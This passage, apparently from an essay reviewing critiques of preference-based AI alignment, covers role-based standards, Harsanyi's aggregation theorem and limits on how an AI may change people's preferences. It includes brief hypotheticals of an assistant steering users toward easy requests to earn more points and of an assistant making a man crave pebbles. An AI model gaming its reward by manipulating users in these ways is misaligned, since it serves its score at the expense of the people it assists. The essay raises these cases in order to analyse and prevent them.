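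Someone torn between music and medicine can judge each career by several standards but be unable to say which is better overall, and the model can leave that ranking blank. When people do combine their values, someone still has to describe how. Armstrong gave this task to his synthesis, except that the model describes a process in the person and may stop without an answer.

The paper also suggests that an AI could infer what people want despite their errors by treating many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited thinking time, and by giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. The paper says this may avoid the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, which favoring simple explanations does not. It may well, but only because it makes the normative assumption that people use their limited powers of thought reasonably well. The paper more or less acknowledges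 this when it describes the approach as having normative appeal.

The second thesis matters for the design of AI systems. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for each easy request it completes and 4 for each hard one. The designers intend the points to guide its work on a given request. But if it maximises its total over time, it can score more by persuading the user to make easy requests. The paper proposes that the assistant rank outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of requests. It would then have no preference between helping with an easy request and a hard one, and no reason to steer the user. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build large systems that lack preferences in this way.

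On the third thesis, the paper argues that an RLHF rater who says one answer follows the instructions better than another is usually judging the answers by a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves. A dog show judge can similarly give first place to a breed they wouldn't want to own. On this reading, RLHF already aligns chatbots with something like a role, although its developers describe it as alignment with human preferences.

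On this account, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse a request to harm somebody else. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to meet this standard, but those preferences do not determine everything it does.

Against the fourth thesis, the paper takes on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the AI's preferences also satisfy the conditions and follow any preference that all the people share. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum,

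U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The paper replies that people's preferences have gaps, so individual utility functions may not exist, and that utility theory doesn't supply the weights for combining them. It also points out that adding up people's answers can miss what designers care about. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. If the designers also care about the writers of those stories, they might reasonably give the writers a veto.

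### Roles instead of a search for agents

*Beyond Preferences* rejects the satisfaction of preferences as the goal but never proposes a way to locate a person in a world model. Someone can therefore give up preferences as the target without looking for agents in physics, though Wentworth's and Kosoy's work might suggest otherwise. A social role usually specifies whom it serves. Ruth's doctor acts for Ruth, her firm's accountant acts for the firm, and a marriage counsellor has some duty to both her and Owen. None of them needs a formula to determine whether the couple is one agent or two.

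This is an advantage in ordinary life, where people already know the roles. It helps less with a system that has no human counterpart, such as an AI that runs much of an economy. A role also does not remove the need to recognise people. A program given a physical description of a room still has to find the patient before it can behave like a good doctor.

The proposal is closest to Shah's position, and it partially answers Worley's objection that "help" relies on an unstated theory of "want". Designers could use people's judgements about particular cases to teach an AI the standard of good help, without first defining a preference. But the paper describes judging whether an action is helpful as estimating the other person's goals. An assistant that did not know whether Nora wanted her wood healthy or felled could meet very few standards of helpfulness.

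The standards also depend partly on what people want, because when people have not actually agreed on any, the paper would use the ones they would agree to. The paper argues that people can agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. For example, drivers with different destinations can all accept a speed limit. This is plausible for familiar services, but people who have never seen a technology may have no settled view about which rules they would accept.

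In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) extends the critique to professions. Nurses may concentrate on a patient's overall care and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, and an AI that learned from their pooled preferences could lose this difference. Li also cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. But she cautions that under the alternative, where communities have to work out and communicate their own standards, those with better institutions for doing so may get better-aligned systems, which could increase existing inequalities.

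### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think most such work focuses on which values an AI should serve and neglects how the AI changes them. They treat preferences as part of the state of the world, alongside the person's beliefs and surroundings, and assume that every interaction may alter all three. A person's preferences have layers, from passing urges to goals, commitments and general values. All of these can be real at a given time even though the person constructed them.

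An AI on this model still tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only within five constraints. It should

- avoid creating conflict between the layers
- produce a course of events that the person would later endorse
- limit its influence on their preferences
- avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate
- preserve their options when it is unsure what they want

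The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. The man whose assistant made him crave pebbles instead of orchids would endorse the change, because he now loves pebbles. If later endorsement were the only constraint, it would permit this manipulation, which the limit on influence is supposed to prevent.

To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the AI's policy with those they would have under some baseline. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, they require

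Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every time t,

where designers choose the limits B and δ. They intend the second condition to limit how fast preferences change. As written, it limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, so a sudden shift of size δ is allowed. The sum also penalises lasting changes heavily. If an assistant reduces Helen's liking for cake by 0.05 on some scale and the change lasts 100 days, it uses up 5 units of the budget. If it raises her liking by 0.5 for one day, it uses up only 0.5.

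Helen wants the lasting change, so a strict limit could stop the assistant from giving her the help she asked for. The designers could choose a different baseline, such as what would happen with a good friend's help. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education and acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly for addiction. But choosing between baselines means deciding which changes in Helen are acceptable, and her present preferences may not be enough to decide that.

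They describe their constraints as one possible set, leave the measures and limits unspecified, and have not tested the framework on people or machines. They also note that an AI cannot observe a person's preferences or beliefs and has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. The theorem about planners and rewards therefore applies here too, with the added difficulty that the preferences change while the AI is trying to measure them.

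### Preferences as evidence

Someone can accept nearly all of this criticism and still use preferences. *Beyond Preferences* concludes that they "can serve as proxies for our values", though not as the target. People's choices and statements are imperfect evidence of what they value, but an AI that ignored them would have to rely on its designers' views or on general facts about people, which are little help in working out whether Nora cares about her wood.

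The casino results show how such evidence can be useful even when it is biased. Players put the higher price on the long shot in 415 of the 484 favourable pairs, so we learn little about a particular player from a high price on a long shot. In 44 pairs, a player both chose the safe bet and priced it higher. Those answers are better evidence of a real liking for safety, because the player gave them despite the usual pull of the large prize. An AI could act on them with some confidence. When a player's choice and prices conflict, it could ask again or leave the decision to the player, and for bets as evenly matched as these, a mistake would cost little on average.

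However, an AI can't correct for a bias unless it knows which influences on people's answers are biases. Lichtenstein and Slovic call the pull of the large prize a bias because it makes people's prices disagree with their choices. A player could reply that his prices were right and his choices were too timid, since he enjoys the casino for the chance of a big win.
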